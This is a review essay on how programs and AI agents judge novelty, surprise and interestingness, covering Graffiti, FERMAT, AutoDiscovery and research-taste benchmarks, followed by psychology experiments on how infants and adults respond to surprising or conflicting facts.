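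Suppose the program is looking for upper bounds on *α*, the largest number of points we can choose in a graph without any two being joined by a line. In the table, *n* is the number of points, *d* is the smallest number of lines meeting at any point, and *m* is the largest number of lines we can choose without any two sharing a point.

| Graph | *α* | *n* − 1 | *n* − *d* | *n* − *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
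| Triangle | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Square | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Star (one centre joined to three points) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Path of four points | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the program has only the triangle, square and star, and first considers *n* − 1. This is never less than *α*, so the program keeps it. It also keeps *n* − *d*, which is closer to *α* for the triangle and square. It then rejects *n* − *m*, which does not improve on *n* − *d* for any of the three graphs. If the program also had the path, it would keep *n* − *m*, which gives the exact value of 2 for that graph, while both earlier bounds give 3.

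The rule rejects trivial variations automatically. The bound *n* + 5 is true and may be new to the program, but it is worse than *n* − 1 for every graph. If the program also discards bounds that later ones make redundant, it never holds more bounds than graphs. However, the rule can reject a good bound because the collection lacks the right example, as happened with *n* − *m*. It can also keep a false bound if the collection contains no counterexample.

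Graffiti's conjectures attracted mathematicians. In 1988, Fan Chung proved its conjecture that the average distance between points in a connected graph is never more than *α*. For the path of four points, the average distance is about 1.67 and *α* is 2. Attracting mathematicians is better evidence of value than rediscovering a textbook result, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the Dalmatian rule, because Graffiti used several heuristics over the years. Later programs, including TxGraffiti, have continued the approach.

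### FERMAT

*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) compared several measures of interestingness in a single system, FERMAT. The system keeps a network of definitions, conjectures and theorems, and repeatedly chooses an action that adds to it. Nine kinds of action make definitions, for example by combining two concepts, negating one, or counting the objects that satisfy one. Four make conjectures, such as that one concept implies another or that nothing satisfies a concept. FERMAT can also use an automatic theorem prover to try to prove or disprove a conjecture.

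FERMAT can produce an important concept in a few actions. To define the primes, it can start from "*x* divides *y*", count the values of *x* that satisfy this to get the number of divisors of *y*, and then require that number to be 2.

The researchers listed 180 targets in number theory, including concepts, theorems and conjectures, from an introductory textbook. FERMAT received one point each time it produced a target. They tested each fixed measure in 64 episodes of 60 seconds. The results below are for episodes that began with basic arithmetic, including addition, multiplication and divisibility.

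| What guided the search | Mean number of targets found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.44 |
| Parsimony (few inputs) | 4.85 |
| Novelty | 5.14 |
| Applicability (many examples) | 5.71 |
| HR's measures with equal weights | 5.93 |
| Comprehensibility (few steps to construct) | 8.55 |
| Measure evolved by FunSearch | 22.41 |
| Measure evolved by EvoAbstract | 23.98 |

Choosing by novelty scored barely higher than choosing at random, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Novelty scored slightly lower than random choice in two other tests, one starting from only zero, equality and the operation of adding one, and the other in a different area of algebra.

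But these results may say little about novelty, because the formula that Tsoukalas and colleagues printed for it measures something close to the opposite:

novelty = number of concepts with the same examples ÷ total number of concepts

If a theory has ten concepts and four of them have identical examples, this formula gives each of the four a score of 0.4, while a concept that shares its examples with no other scores only 0.1. HR's measure, by contrast, gave low scores to groupings that had occurred often. The formula may be a misprint, but if the program used it as printed, the experiment tested a preference for sameness. This would also affect the equal-weights result, which includes the measure.

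Even with the formula reversed, FERMAT could treat a repeated concept as novel. It stores only some examples of each concept, so two definitions of the same concept may seem different because it has recorded different examples for each. Checking every pair of definitions for equivalence would solve this, but the researchers found that it took too much computation as the theories grew.

### Evolving a measure

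FunSearch and EvoAbstract performed far better because they searched for a measure instead of using a fixed one. In both methods, a language model writes short programs that score concepts, FERMAT tests the programs, and the model writes new versions based on the best ones. EvoAbstract also periodically extracts useful pieces of code and saves them in a library for later programs to reuse.

The best measures combined several features. EvoAbstract's programs included code for the balance between a concept's examples and non-examples, the variety of actions used to construct it, and its uniqueness. So novelty may be a useful part of a measure, though the researchers did not test how much each part contributed.

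The library made no clear difference on the arithmetic task. EvoAbstract averaged 1.57 more targets than FunSearch, but each method was run only four times, and EvoAbstract's results varied widely. FunSearch did better on the other two tasks. Tsoukalas and colleagues suggest that the library made the model more likely to keep reusing the same ideas.

A more serious reason for caution about the evolved measures is that both methods chose programs by how many of the textbook targets they found, and the researchers then judged the final programs on the same targets. The fixed measures had no such tuning. The experiment shows that a program can learn to find these 180 items much more often, but not that it would recognise an important concept missing from the list. A fairer test would evolve a measure on half the targets and score it on the other half, or evolve it on number theory and test it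 on graphs.

Success in FERMAT also means rediscovering concepts already in a textbook, so a new and important concept would get no reward, just like a worthless one. Introductory textbooks favour concepts with short definitions, which may partly explain why comprehensibility did so well. What textbooks teach beginners is only one indication of what mathematicians value. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, instead used the results that mathematicians single out in formal libraries and papers.

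The best average was only about 13 per cent of the targets. When FERMAT started from arithmetic, the evolved measures led it to powers and primes, but it rarely produced the conjectures on the list. By the time it found the primes, its theory had often grown so large that it had little chance of choosing a useful next step with them. One of the best measures also scored equality too highly, which filled the theory with redundant statements. FunSearch and EvoAbstract both used GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model than today's best, so these totals don't show what current systems could find.

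### Why novelty works better in a maze

An enclosed maze has a limited number of places where the robot can finish, and many different networks steer it to the same one. A program that keeps looking for new finishing places will therefore probably reach the goal eventually. Lehman and Stanley's program could detect success because it checked whether each robot had reached the goal, even though it did not reward robots for getting closer.

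The supply of new mathematical statements is unlimited. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) give the deliberately silly example of joining every pair of true statements in a set with "and", then doing the same with the results, and so on. Ten statements grow to roughly a hundred, then 10,000, and after four rounds to about 10^16. All of these are true and almost all are new, but none adds any information to the original ten.

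HR's method of comparing examples removes many such repetitions, but it still leaves too many possibilities. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways to divide the numbers from 1 to 20 into those that satisfy a definition and those that don't. "Equal to 3, 8 or 17" may be as novel as "prime", because no other definition in the theory has the same examples. A program looking for new groupings could spend a very long time on definitions like this.

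The number of possible behaviours does not fully explain the difference, however. Lehman and Stanley also recorded each robot's position 200 times during its journey, so that robots could differ in their route as well as their finishing point. This created far more ways to be novel, yet the program solved the hard maze about as quickly as before. They suggest that NEAT helped by starting with small networks, because erratic routes generally require complicated networks and so appear later in the search.

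The nearest equivalent in mathematics is to try simple definitions first, which is roughly what comprehensibility rewards. Comprehensibility was the best of the fixed measures in FERMAT, so a program might do well by looking for the newest concepts among the simplest. The experiment did not test that combination by itself. Trying simple definitions first also has a limit, since some important concepts take many steps to construct.

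The Dalmatian rule solves the problem differently, by counting a bound as new only if it improves what the program knows about a particular graph. This works because one bound can be better than another in a precise sense. The definition of a prime number is not better than that of a square in this sense. A program that invents definitions therefore has to find out what it can prove with them, which takes far more effort than checking whether they are new.

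## Experiments on AI agents that seek surprising findings

A table of data can suggest far more hypotheses than anyone could test. If it has 20 columns of yes-or-no answers, there are 190 pairs of columns that might be related. If we can also limit each test to rows with particular values in one or two other columns, there are more than 120,000 possible tests, and few of the results would interest a scientist.

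*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that chooses which hypotheses to test by Bayesian surprise, a measure of how far evidence moves a reasoner's beliefs. Unlike most research agents, which start with a question from a person, AutoDiscovery starts with only a dataset and a limit on how many hypotheses it may test, so its choices depend heavily on how its reward is defined.

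### How AutoDiscovery works

At each step, a language model proposes an analysis and a hypothesis about what the analysis will show. The agent then writes the code, runs it and checks the output. It measures surprise by how the results change a language model's beliefs. It asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the results and then with them. The model's answers vary at random, so the share of "true" answers roughly measures its confidence.

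The agent turns these answers into Beta distributions, treating each "true" like a head and each "false" like a tail from a coin of unknown bias:

belief before = Beta(1 + "true" answers before, 1 + "false" answers before)

belief after = Beta(1 + "true" answers from both rounds, 1 + "false" answers from both rounds)

The second formula includes both rounds because language models tend to ignore their prior beliefs when given new evidence. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with the claim that health strongly predicts lifespan, in which GPT-4o's confidence was 0.96. After they gave it 25 facts supporting the claim and 25 contradicting it, its confidence fell to 0.51, about what the evidence alone would imply. The combined formula gave 0.74.

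Suppose the hypothesis is that pupils in smaller classes get higher reading scores, and the model answers "true" 24 times out of 30. Its belief is Beta(25, 7), which has a mean of 0.78. The analysis finds no such relationship, and the model now answers "true" only 3 times out of 30. The new belief is Beta(28, 34), which has a mean of 0.45. Because the mean has crossed 0.5, the agent counts a surprise and gives the hypothesis a reward of 1. If the mean had stayed above 0.5, the reward would have been 0. The table compares this case with two others, all with made-up counts.

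| "True" answers before | "True" answers after | Mean belief before | Mean belief after | Bayesian surprise | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 7.6 nats | 1 |
| 24 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 4.0 nats | 0 |
| 16 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.24 nats | 1 |

Belief changes much more in the second case than in the third, but only the third earns a reward. In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues replaced this all-or-nothing reward with one that grows with the change in the mean. They also let the model answer "maybe" or decline to comment, because a model with no information about a hypothesis would otherwise look the same as one with strong evidence on both sides.

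The rewards guide a search through a tree of hypotheses. The agent extends a branch by showing the language model the experiments that led to that point and asking for another. To decide which branch to extend, it gives each one a score:

score = share of the branch's tests that were surprises + *C* × √(2 ln *N* / *n*)

*n* is the number of tests in the branch, *N* is the number in the larger branch it belongs to, and *C* sets how strongly the agent favours branches it has rarely tried. Suppose *C* is 1 and a larger branch with 12 tests contains two smaller ones. The first has produced 6 surprises in 10 tests, and the second none in 2. Their scores are about 1.3 and 1.6, so the agent returns to the second. If further tests there produce no surprises, it will soon go back to the first. The first part of the score helps only if surprises cluster, so that a branch with several is likely to contain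 more.

### Surprise, interest and usefulness

Agarwal and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from fields including biology, economics and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5 to 29 per cent more surprises than rival search methods, and it found the most on 17 of the datasets. All the methods used the same reward, so these results show that AutoDiscovery's tree search was good at finding surprises but don't test whether surprises are worth finding. The advantage also depended on the language model. With o4-mini in place of GPT-4o, a simpler search that always extended the most rewarding branch did just as well.

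Another experiment compared Bayesian surprise with three other rewards. For these, the agent asked the language model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. The researchers then recruited people online to rate more than 500 of the resulting hypotheses, with three raters for each.

| What the search rewarded | Hypotheses that surprised people | Average interest (0 to 1) | Average usefulness (0 to 1) |
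|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says it is surprising | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says it is interesting | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says it is useful | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring a change in the model's answers was therefore much better at finding things that surprised people than asking the model what was surprising. Agarwal and colleagues call the raters domain experts, but they needed a master's degree or doctorate in a broad area such as engineering or natural science. They typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis. Lack of expertise doesn't seem to explain the result, though, since the figure was 62 per cent for raters who knew the subject well and 64 per cent for those who knew little about it.

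Searching for Bayesian surprise produced six times as many surprises for people as asking the model what was surprising, but people's ratings of interest and usefulness barely differed between the four rewards. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that these qualities are too subjective to guide a search. People may also have rated the hypotheses too generously to reveal a difference, since the average ratings were all about three-quarters of the maximum.

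These ratings are also a poor test of surprise because people in the survey rated each hypothesis without being told what the analysis had found. Someone who expects smaller classes to help, and never learns that the data show otherwise, isn't surprised, so their rating can't show whether surprise makes a finding interesting. The ratings are therefore only weak evidence against using surprise as a guide, and no evidence for it.

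Some surprises are also likely to be false. If an agent tests 500 relationships that don't exist, and accepts any result that would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, it will accept about 25 of them. Many of these will be unexpected because they are false, so a reward for surprise will favour them. A dataset full of unrelated columns could have much the same effect as the noisy television. Small datasets can cause the opposite mistake. In one analysis of 80 people, AutoDiscovery found no interaction between education and brain disease, but a sample that small could easily miss a real one. If the model had expected the interaction, the agent might have counted its absence as a discovery.

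Two people checked 175 tests from one dataset and judged about 98 per cent suitable and correctly carried out. This is reassuring about the agent's programming, but a correct analysis can still give a misleading result by chance. Checking surprising findings on fresh data would be a better safeguard against this.

### Surprises that earlier findings explain

AutoDiscovery could also earn several rewards for essentially one discovery. Suppose it finds that reading scores are no higher in smaller classes, and next tests maths scores. The first result makes a similar result for maths less surprising. But the original agent prompted the model about maths without mentioning the reading result, so it could count a second surprise of the same size.

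Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, measured how often this happened. They tested 200 hypotheses in each run on five datasets, and showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its initial belief. The average number of surprises fell 37 per cent, from about 85 to 53. This is a net figure, since more than half of the original surprises disappeared but the earlier findings made some other results more surprising.

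Specialists agreed that many of the surprises were redundant, though they identified a smaller share. They judged that earlier findings had already revealed 13 of 44 surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

Showing the model all its earlier findings worked slightly less well than showing it the 25 most similar ones, and in longer runs it took about eight times as much text. So the agent had to select which earlier results to consider even when deciding whether a result was surprising.

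Agarwal and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, which was to reward only surprises that remained after the model had seen the earlier findings. The agent found almost the same number of lasting surprises as before, because the reward influenced which branch it extended but it still picked at random from the hypotheses waiting on that branch.

The researchers therefore changed how the agent picked hypotheses. It discarded duplicates of earlier ones, and also any hypothesis whose result was probably predictable because the earlier findings shifted the model's belief in it by more than 0.2. From the rest, it chose the one least similar to those it had already tested. With 500 hypotheses per run, these changes increased the number of lasting surprises by 31 per cent. Compared with a version of the original search that also removed duplicates, the increase was only 13 per cent, so about half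 of the gain came from removing them.

This suggests that novelty helps keep a search for surprises from repeating itself, even though novelty alone is a poor guide to mathematical concepts. However, the researchers used the same model and the same 25 earlier findings both to discard predictable hypotheses and to count lasting surprises, which probably favoured their method. They also didn't test whether people found the lasting surprises more valuable.

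Another drawback is that the filter can discard hypotheses whose tests would reveal anomalies. Suppose ten earlier findings suggest that a hypothesis is true, but it is actually false. Testing it would reveal an anomaly that might be the most important result of the run. But the filter would discard it untested, because the earlier findings would have changed the model's belief by a large amount. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses that deserve another look when the evidence conflicts.

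### Are these agents curious?

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that most agents built on language models are not curious. They propose that a curious agent should meet four conditions:

- It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- Its observations improve those predictions during the investigation.
- It chooses actions partly because it expects to learn from them.
- It retains what it has learned after the original observations are no longer in its context, the limited amount of text that a language model can use at once.

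Open-ended research adds a fifth condition, that the agent must also choose what to investigate. An agent that designs its own experiments on a subject chosen by a person can meet the first four conditions but not the fifth.

These conditions exclude several methods that researchers describe as exploration or curiosity. Some systems reward a language model for writing text it would normally be unlikely to produce. This encourages variety, but the reward depends on the model's own output, so the model can get it without learning anything about the world. Other systems keep notes on past failures, which can help an agent avoid repeating a mistake but does not make it look for the most informative experiment.

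AutoDiscovery does much better by these standards. Amayuelas and colleagues credit it with choosing actions according to what it expects to learn. They also think it comes close to choosing its own questions, although people still supply the datasets. But the follow-up study shows a weakness in how the original version met the second condition. It used earlier results to generate new hypotheses but not to update its expectations about them, so it counted many predictable results as surprises.

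Amayuelas and colleagues consider three objections. One is that language models do learn during an investigation, because their predictions improve as results accumulate in their context. They accept that this learning could satisfy the first two conditions. However, the learning does not by itself make an agent choose informative experiments, and the improvement disappears when the results no longer fit in the context.

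The follow-up to AutoDiscovery partly supports each side. Its agent stored its findings and retrieved relevant ones later, so it could use them without any change to the language model. This suggests that a fixed language model can be part of a system that learns. But more accurate beliefs did not lead to more discoveries until the researchers also changed how the agent chose its next hypothesis. This supports the claim that learning and choosing what to learn are separate abilities.

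Another objection is that agents already interact with their environments, for example by running programs and reading the output. Amayuelas and colleagues reply that an agent can do this without improving its predictions, and cite research in which agents found useful information but failed to act on it. The last objection is that reinforcement learning changes the model itself. They reply that this usually happens in training, before the investigation begins, so it can't help the agent respond to what it has just observed.

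Whether to call these systems curious is partly a matter of definition, but researchers could test for the conditions. They could offer an agent two equally useful actions and see whether it prefers the more informative one. They could also clear its context and check whether its predictions are still better than when it started. An agent could pass both tests and still investigate trivial things.

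### Asking which ideas are interesting

An alternative is to use a language model to predict what people would find interesting. Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune proposed this in OMNI, a 2023 system that chooses tasks for an agent to practise in simulated worlds. An agent that follows learning progress alone may spend its time on minor variations, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four. OMNI combines learning progress with the language model's predictions of which tasks people would find interesting, given those the agent can already do. Agents trained this way learned more than agents that practised random tasks or followed learning progress alone.

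This works well when the model only has to recognise that one task is a trivial variation of another. Research ideas are harder to judge. Rewarding AutoDiscovery for hypotheses that the model rated as interesting did not produce hypotheses that people found noticeably more interesting.

Models also have some difficulty predicting researchers' preferences. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models with experienced AI safety researchers on 92 pairs of research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' choice 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another researcher and 50 per cent for random choice. The test left out pairs on which the researchers lacked strong opinions, so the remaining pairs were probably some of the easier ones.

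A proposal can also look better than it turns out to be. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked researchers who study language-processing software to rate ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang reported a follow-up in 2025 in which 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out an idea. The ideas were assigned at random, which prevented the researchers from choosing ones they expected to succeed. Other researchers then reviewed the finished projects. Scores for the model's ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on every main measure, including novelty, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures after the projects were carried out. Apparent novelty was therefore a poor guide to which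 group of ideas would produce better work.

Language models have improved greatly since those studies, but similar difficulties remain. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models often anticipated a field's general direction but were much worse at anticipating researchers' specific approaches. This is only indirect evidence about the proposals' quality, because an unusual proposal might be better than anything published.

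### Choosing experiments and choosing questions

Current models are much better at choosing experiments when someone has already chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, which reduced the effect of programming ability on the comparison. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

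Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this human standard, meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach a comparable result. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. An average run cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with a human expert. The efficiency result is much better evidence of good judgement than a high rating for a proposal, because it depends on whether the experiments improved the final score.

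The models were still worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was meaningful. Training the same AI system twice can give different scores because training is partly random. The best human researchers measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored improvements smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. If scores usually vary by two points and a new method scores one point higher, a researcher who doesn't know about the variation may spend days investigating an anomaly that is only noise.

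More thinking between experiments may help. When Jaffe and Sherburn required Claude Opus 5.0 to think more between experiments, the model often predicted an experiment's numerical result and stated what would make it stop the experiment early. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38 per cent, but the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no improvement. An agent that has made a prediction can compare it with the result, so it is better able to notice a surprise.

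None of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified contained an entirely new component, nor did any human submission. Success on these tasks came mainly from adjusting and combining known methods. The tasks also had clear scores, which most research lacks. Hiding the scoring method on four tasks roughly halved two models' efficiency, though four tasks are too few to rule out chance.

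TasteVal did not test whether models could choose a worthwhile problem. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a new training method comparable to one that human researchers had recently developed. The agents' best attempts achieved only 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

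The research institute Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that in October the two best models earned an average of 65 per cent of the available marks on tasks that included graphic design and planning research projects. A second round in November included newer models, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings.

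Knowing the relevant facts is not enough to choose the next experiment well. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points in drug discovery and genomics, and asked them what to do next. The best two agents met only about 41 per cent of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratories had decided. Some of the choices that didn't meet the criteria might also have worked. But the agents generally interpreted the earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they already had the knowledge they needed. They had more trouble recognising which part of that knowledge mattered for the next experiment.

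## Experiments on people faced with surprising or conflicting facts

People often seek novelty or surprise without being rewarded or told to, whereas programs do so when their designers reward them for it. Psychologists can therefore study both what draws people's attention and whether pursuing it helps them learn. The evidence is much stronger on attention than on learning.

### Berlyne's list

In *Conflict, Arousal, and Curiosity* (1960), the psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that a few general properties make people curious, including novelty, surprise, complexity and conflict. He called them "collative" properties because people notice them by comparing something with past experience or comparing its parts with each other. Conflict arises when something prompts two incompatible responses, so it includes more than logical contradiction. For example, a drawing of a lion with an elephant's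 head prompts both "lion" and "elephant" when a viewer tries to name the animal.

Berlyne thought that people generally prefer a moderate amount of these properties to very little or a great deal. Interest also differed from enjoyment in experiments he published in 1963, where people tended to rate irregular patterns as more interesting but less pleasing than regular ones.

### Where people look

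Berlyne had no agreed way to calculate how surprising something was. Itti and Baldi used their formula for Bayesian surprise to test whether surprise attracts the eye. They recorded the eye movements of eight people watching 50 video clips of street scenes, television and video games. The clips lasted about 25 minutes in total, and four people watched each one. A program calculated how surprising each part of the picture was when a viewer's gaze began to shift.

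Of the 10,192 gaze shifts, 72 per cent landed on places that were more surprising than average. The figure rose to 84 per cent for places that all four viewers looked at. Surprise was nearly 20 per cent better than the best of five rival measures at distinguishing the places people looked at from random ones.

In 2010, Baldi and Itti reported the result on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Surprise scored 0.7, compared with 0.6 for a simple measure of contrast and 0.8 for predictions based on where other people looked. Surprise therefore scored about two-thirds of the way from chance to the predictions based on other viewers.

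However, the program used only basic visual features such as colour, orientation and motion. It had no information about what the viewers believed, so it might rate a ball rolling through a solid wall as no more surprising than one rolling through an open door. The experiment also measured only where people looked, not whether they learned anything from looking.

### Neither too simple nor too surprising

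Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, tested Berlyne's idea of a preferred middle level on infants aged seven and eight months. In the first experiment, 42 infants watched a box on a screen open and close repeatedly, sometimes with a toy inside and sometimes empty. The sequence ended when the infant looked away for a second, or after a minute at most.

The researchers calculated the surprisal of each event for an ideal learner who, like the person tossing the mystery coin, began with no idea how often the toy would appear. If the toy has appeared ten times out of ten, seeing it again has a surprisal of only 0.13 bits, while finding the box empty has a surprisal of 3.6 bits. If the toy has appeared six times out of ten, finding the box empty has a surprisal of about 1.26 bits. Infants were least likely to look away when the surprisal was around 1.25 bits, and more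 likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising.

The effect was small and only just statistically significant. Each standard step in squared surprisal, which is large at both extremes, raised the chance of looking away by about 5 per cent. In a second experiment, 30 infants watched three boxes, each holding a different object. The effect was much larger, at 31 per cent, or 43 per cent when the ideal-learner model also included which object had appeared just before.

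*The Goldilocks Effect in Infant Auditory Attention* extended the finding to sounds. The evidence from monkeys is less consistent. *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information* reports that macaques moved their eyes fastest to events of intermediate surprisal, but the relationship mostly disappeared when the researchers calculated surprisal from the preceding event and controlled for other factors.

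A preference for intermediate surprisal would steer a learner away from the dark room, but not necessarily away from noise. A box that contains a toy at random half the time produces about 1 bit of surprisal per opening, close to the level that held infants' attention best. Kidd and colleagues did not test whether the preference helps infants learn.

### Learning from impossible events

Other experiments show infants events that seem to violate physical laws or common sense. An infant might watch a ball roll along a platform several times, then see it either stay on a new platform or roll off the end and hover. Critics have suggested that infants look longer at the impossible event only because it looks different, or that the results are mostly noise from small samples.

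*Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 of these studies, with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. Infants looked about 25 per cent longer at an unexpected event than at an expected one, and about 23 per cent longer at an event that was visually new but expected than at the one they had been watching. One test suggested that some studies with weak results were missing from the record, but another did not. Correcting for possible missing studies reduced the effect of unexpected events from 0.29 standard deviations to between 0.17 and 0.23, still clearly above zero.

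Novelty and surprise also seemed to act as separate signals. Infants who quickly lost interest in the repeated event responded more strongly to visual novelty than those who lost interest slowly, but no more strongly to unexpected events. Younger infants responded more strongly than older ones to unexpected events, but not to visual novelty.

Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, asked whether surprise also helps infants learn. They tested 110 infants aged 11 months. In the first experiment, 40 infants watched a possible or an impossible event. For example, a toy car rolled down a ramp and behind a screen. The experimenter then removed the screen to show that a wall had stopped the car or that the car had apparently passed through it. The experimenter then moved the toy up and down while a hidden speaker played a sound, such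 as a squeak.

The researchers tested whether the infants had connected the sound with the toy by showing them the toy beside a new object, first in silence and then with both objects moving while the sound played. An infant who looked at the toy 50 per cent of the time in silence and 70 per cent with the sound would get a learning score of 0.2. The average score was significantly above zero after impossible events, but there was no clear sign of learning after possible ones.

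Stahl and Feigenson could rule out longer looking as the explanation, because every infant had the same ten seconds to look at the outcome and the two groups looked for about equally long. They also ruled out a simple attraction to the toy, because infants did not look at it more when a different sound played. In another experiment, they introduced a new toy straight after the impossible event and taught infants its sound. The infants showed no sign of learning it, so the surprise had not simply made them more alert to everything.

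In the last experiment, 40 infants had a minute to play with the toy and a new object. Those who had seen an impossible event preferred the toy involved in it. Infants who had seen the toy pass through a wall were more inclined to bang it, while those who had seen it hover in the air were more inclined to drop it. Surprise led the infants to sensible tests of what they had seen, but the experimenters had staged the events with ordinary toys, so banging or dropping them could not have revealed how the illusion worked.

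### Replications and a contrary result

Most of the main comparisons in these experiments involved groups of only 10 or 20 infants, so follow-up studies matter. Several support the findings about exploration and learning:

- Sim and Xu showed 13-month-olds an experimenter apparently drawing balls at random from boxes of many colours. The infants later spent more time exploring a box that had produced balls of only one colour, according to Perez and Feigenson (2022).
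- Stahl and Feigenson (2017), in *Expectancy violations promote learning in young children*, found that children aged three to six learned a new word better after the object involved had done something impossible.
- The title of a 2025 paper by Cao and colleagues, which the Lab for Child Development's *Surprise-Induced Learning* page lists, is "Violations of social expectations enhance infants' learning".

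The last two come from the same research group as the original study, so they are less independent than the first.

In *Does surprise enhance infant memory?*, Csink, Mareschal and Gliga showed 41 infants aged 17 months pictures of 20 familiar objects and gave half of the objects the wrong name. The infants' pupils widened more after the wrong names, a common sign of surprise. In a later memory test, their pupils responded differently to old and new pictures, but the infants showed no sign of remembering the misnamed objects better than the others.

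This does not directly contradict Stahl and Feigenson, because recognising a picture is different from learning a new fact about an object. A wrong name might also teach an infant more about the speaker than about the object. Still, Stahl and Feigenson inferred surprise from the design of their experiment, whereas Csink and colleagues measured it. Their result suggests that surprise does not automatically improve memory for whatever caused it.

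Infants can also learn from other people what to find surprising. Wu, Merrick and Gweon (2024), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, tested 156 infants aged 12 to 18 months. An experimenter drew a ball from a box, looked at it with a surprised or unsurprised expression, and then showed it to the infant. After an unsurprised expression, infants looked longer at a ball of an improbable colour than at one of a probable colour. After a surprised expression, this difference disappeared or reversed. The infants apparently took the surprised expression as a sign that something unusual was coming.

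### Unwelcome data

Adults often have a theory to defend, so a surprising fact may also be unwelcome. In 1993, the psychologists Clark Chinn and William Brewer used examples from psychology and the history of science to describe seven responses to anomalous data. They classified each response by whether the person accepts the data, explains them, and changes the theory. The table applies their scheme to an invented case in which someone who believes dinosaurs were cold-blooded learns that dinosaur bones contain dense blood vessels like those of mammals.

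| Response | Accepts the data? | Explains them? | Changes the theory? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | No | No | No | Carries on without mentioning the bones |
| Rejecting | No | Yes, as an error | No | "The samples were damaged." |
| Excluding | Perhaps | No | No | "My theory isn't about bones." |
| Holding in abeyance | Yes | Not yet | No | "Someone will explain this later." |
| Reinterpreting | Yes | Yes | No | "Fast growth causes this, not warm blood." |
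| Making a minor change | Yes | Yes | Slightly | "A few species were warm-blooded." |
| Changing the theory | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Dinosaurs were warm-blooded." |

Chinn and Brewer later tested the scheme on undergraduates, and in 1998 they added an eighth response, uncertainty about whether the data are valid. They argued that people are more likely to change a theory when the data are credible and hard to reinterpret, and when a plausible alternative theory is available.

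The scheme describes what people conclude but not how they spend their time afterwards. Someone who holds a result in abeyance might forget it or work on it for years, and someone who rejects a result might repeat the experiment to find the error.

### Unexpected results in the laboratory

In the 1990s, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year observing leading molecular biology laboratories, recording their meetings and interviewing the researchers. In 2004, Jonathan Fugelsang, Dunbar and colleagues reported that more than half of the results they had analysed from such meetings disagreed with the researchers' predictions. The researchers usually blamed the method first, suspecting, for example, a contaminated sample or the wrong temperature. They were more willing to revise their theories if the result recurred. Students in a simulated research task behaved similarly.

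This first response is often reasonable, though it can look like a bias in favour of the theory. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a theory is wrong, and a 20 per cent chance that any one run of an experiment has a fault. Suppose also that either problem would produce an unexpected result, and that nothing else would. After one unexpected result, there is an 83 per cent chance that the run had a fault and a 21 per cent chance that the theory is wrong. (These add up to more than 100 because both may be true.) If a second run also gives an unexpected result, the chance that the theory is wrong rises to 57 per cent, and after a third it is 87 per cent.

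The calculation assumes that faults in different runs are independent. If every run uses the same contaminated chemical, repeating the experiment provides no new evidence, and the researcher should change the method instead. The calculation also doesn't justify blaming the method without checking it. Faults can make a false theory look right, so researchers who check only unwelcome results will remove the errors that count against their theory and keep the ones that favour it. This creates a bias even if each check is careful.

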